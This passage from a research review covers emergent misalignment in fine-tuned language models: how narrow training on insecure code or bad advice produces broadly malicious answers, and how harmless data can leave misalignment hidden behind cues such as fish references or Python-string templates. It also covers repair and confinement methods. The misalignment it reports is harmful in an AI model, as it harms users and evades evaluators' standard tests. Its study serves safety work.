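The original model also affects which questions receive bad answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before harmful fine-tuning. These activations predicted 20% to 50% of the later variation in alignment scores. The fine-tuned model also tended to give worse answers to questions that the raw pretrained model had answered more harmfully, though the correlation was only about 0.3.

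The effect also depends on the data. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions, and the shifts were generally more alike for test questions whose activations were already similar to those of the training questions. At one layer, this initial similarity explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, while projections onto random directions explained about 3%. The activation studies covered only two closely related Qwen models and small sets of added weights, so the result may not hold as strongly in other settings.

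Forgetting may contribute too, since any narrow training might erode part of a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, and even the answers with the most upvotes caused some misalignment, though less than those with the most downvotes. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

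### How unevenly the effect spreads

Emergent misalignment varies between prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested models on 822 prompts from real users. For each prompt, they measured its distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations and how malicious the fine-tuned model's answer was.

The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The distances came from the model before fine-tuning, so the test isn't circular. But the correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker.

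The format of the training examples had a large influence on misalignment. Li and colleagues converted examples between advice and computer code while keeping the content the same. On average, the format that caused less misalignment caused 52.5% less than the other. Kim and colleagues found that gradients often align by the form of an answer, which also suggests that format matters.

#### One direction or several?

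These results also count against the idea that all harmful training pushes a model in the same "evil" direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions that Li and colleagues found after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated (−0.04).

They then removed each direction from the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the share to 15.3%.

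Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the toxic persona feature in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including the one trained on insecure code. Models may differ in how much their representations of bad behaviour overlap. But the insecure-code version still misbehaved in a noticeably different way from the others, so versions that share a feature can behave differently.

#### Misalignment behind a cue

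Adding harmless data can prevent or reduce misalignment, but it may not remove every effect of the narrow training. Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-4o when half the code in its training data was secure. When they trained an already misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, so the repair spread between subjects, as the misalignment had. However, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

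Dubiński and colleagues showed that standard test questions can miss much of the remaining misalignment. They asked models similar questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
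|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching and similar purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |

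In the last row, the cue was a reference to the sea or fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fourth row shows that the educational requests did not completely prevent broad misalignment in GPT-4.1, which qualifies the original control experiment. In GPT-4o, the corresponding effect was only 0.3–0.4%.

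An update's effect can therefore be diffuse across subjects but local to a context. The cued questions were about gender roles, wishes or boredom, not computer security, so the bad behaviour had spread to subjects far from those in the training data. The harmless data mainly taught the model when not to behave badly.

The speed of repair is also uncertain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and later harmful training hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested one model with only eight questions, but their result shows that the effect of a difference in answer length can be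 mistaken for a change in values.

### Confining what the model learns

Some methods try to prevent a bad trait from spreading without changing which examples the model trains on. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. The instruction makes malicious answers less surprising, so the model learns less from them. Preventative steering instead adds the malicious direction to the model's activations during training.

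Grant and colleagues tested inoculation and steering on the openly malicious data. Without either method, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice. Inoculation reduced the score to 31.6 and steering to 33.3. At these settings, a model trained on malicious answers in capital letters still wrote in capitals about half the time. Stronger settings prevented almost all of the malice, but also much of the harmless use of capitals. The methods can therefore also stop a model from learning useful behaviour from the same data.

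Inoculation can also leave behind a cue that triggers misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious and evil. The trained model gave some misaligned answers when a new instruction merely described it as truth-seeking or honest, though the original model did not.

#### Choosing which memories to train

Another approach is to restrict which weights an update can change. This is difficult in an ordinary feedforward layer because most inputs use many of the same weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) took a language model with about 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its 22 feedforward layers with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, like a neuron in the key-value picture of factual recall. For each token, four lookups each select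 the 32 slots whose keys match best and add a weighted mixture of their values to the output.

If two unrelated tokens each used 32 slots at random, they would share only 0.001 slots on average, so training the values for one would almost never affect the other. In practice, many tokens share the slots that help with grammar or other general features of text, so training every slot that a new fact activates still causes considerable forgetting.

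Lin and colleagues therefore trained only the slots that were unusually active on the new data. They gave slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores zero, however often the new data uses it. For a slot that appears in only nine, the logarithm is 4.6. The score thus protects commonly used parts of the memory, much as the ROME editing method makes smaller changes along directions that many inputs share.

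In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of one fact, and training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by the fall in F1 on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall in score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| Training LoRA adapters | 71% |
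| Training selected memory slots | 11% |

The memory method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. LoRA trains few weights, but this did not keep the change local, because its adapters affect the processing of every token.

The memory architecture alone did not prevent forgetting. Training all the memory model's weights caused severe forgetting, and choosing slots only by how often the new data used them caused more forgetting than the full score did. Switching the optimiser from AdamW (Adam with weight decay) to plain gradient descent further reduced forgetting in the memory method. It also reduced forgetting in the other two methods, but they then learned less.

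A single fact seems to need few slots. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that all the paraphrases of a fact shared with the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. One question, about the name of the cat in a television comedy, had 169 shared slots, but training 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Developers can also add such a memory to an existing model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feedforward layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory layers. This damaged the model at first, so they trained the new layers on general instructions before teaching the model trivia. Training selected memory slots then taught the trivia faster than training all the weights did, and caused less forgetting in mathematics.

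Goyal and colleagues compared Lin and colleagues' score for choosing slots with a new one based on how far a slot's use departed from its normal share. Lin and colleagues' score preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions, and the new score did better on another.

Both studies tested how much a model forgot and whether it could answer questions about what it had just learned, but not whether it could draw conclusions from the new facts. Confining an update to a few slots might make that harder, since models often fail to draw such conclusions even after ordinary fine-tuning.
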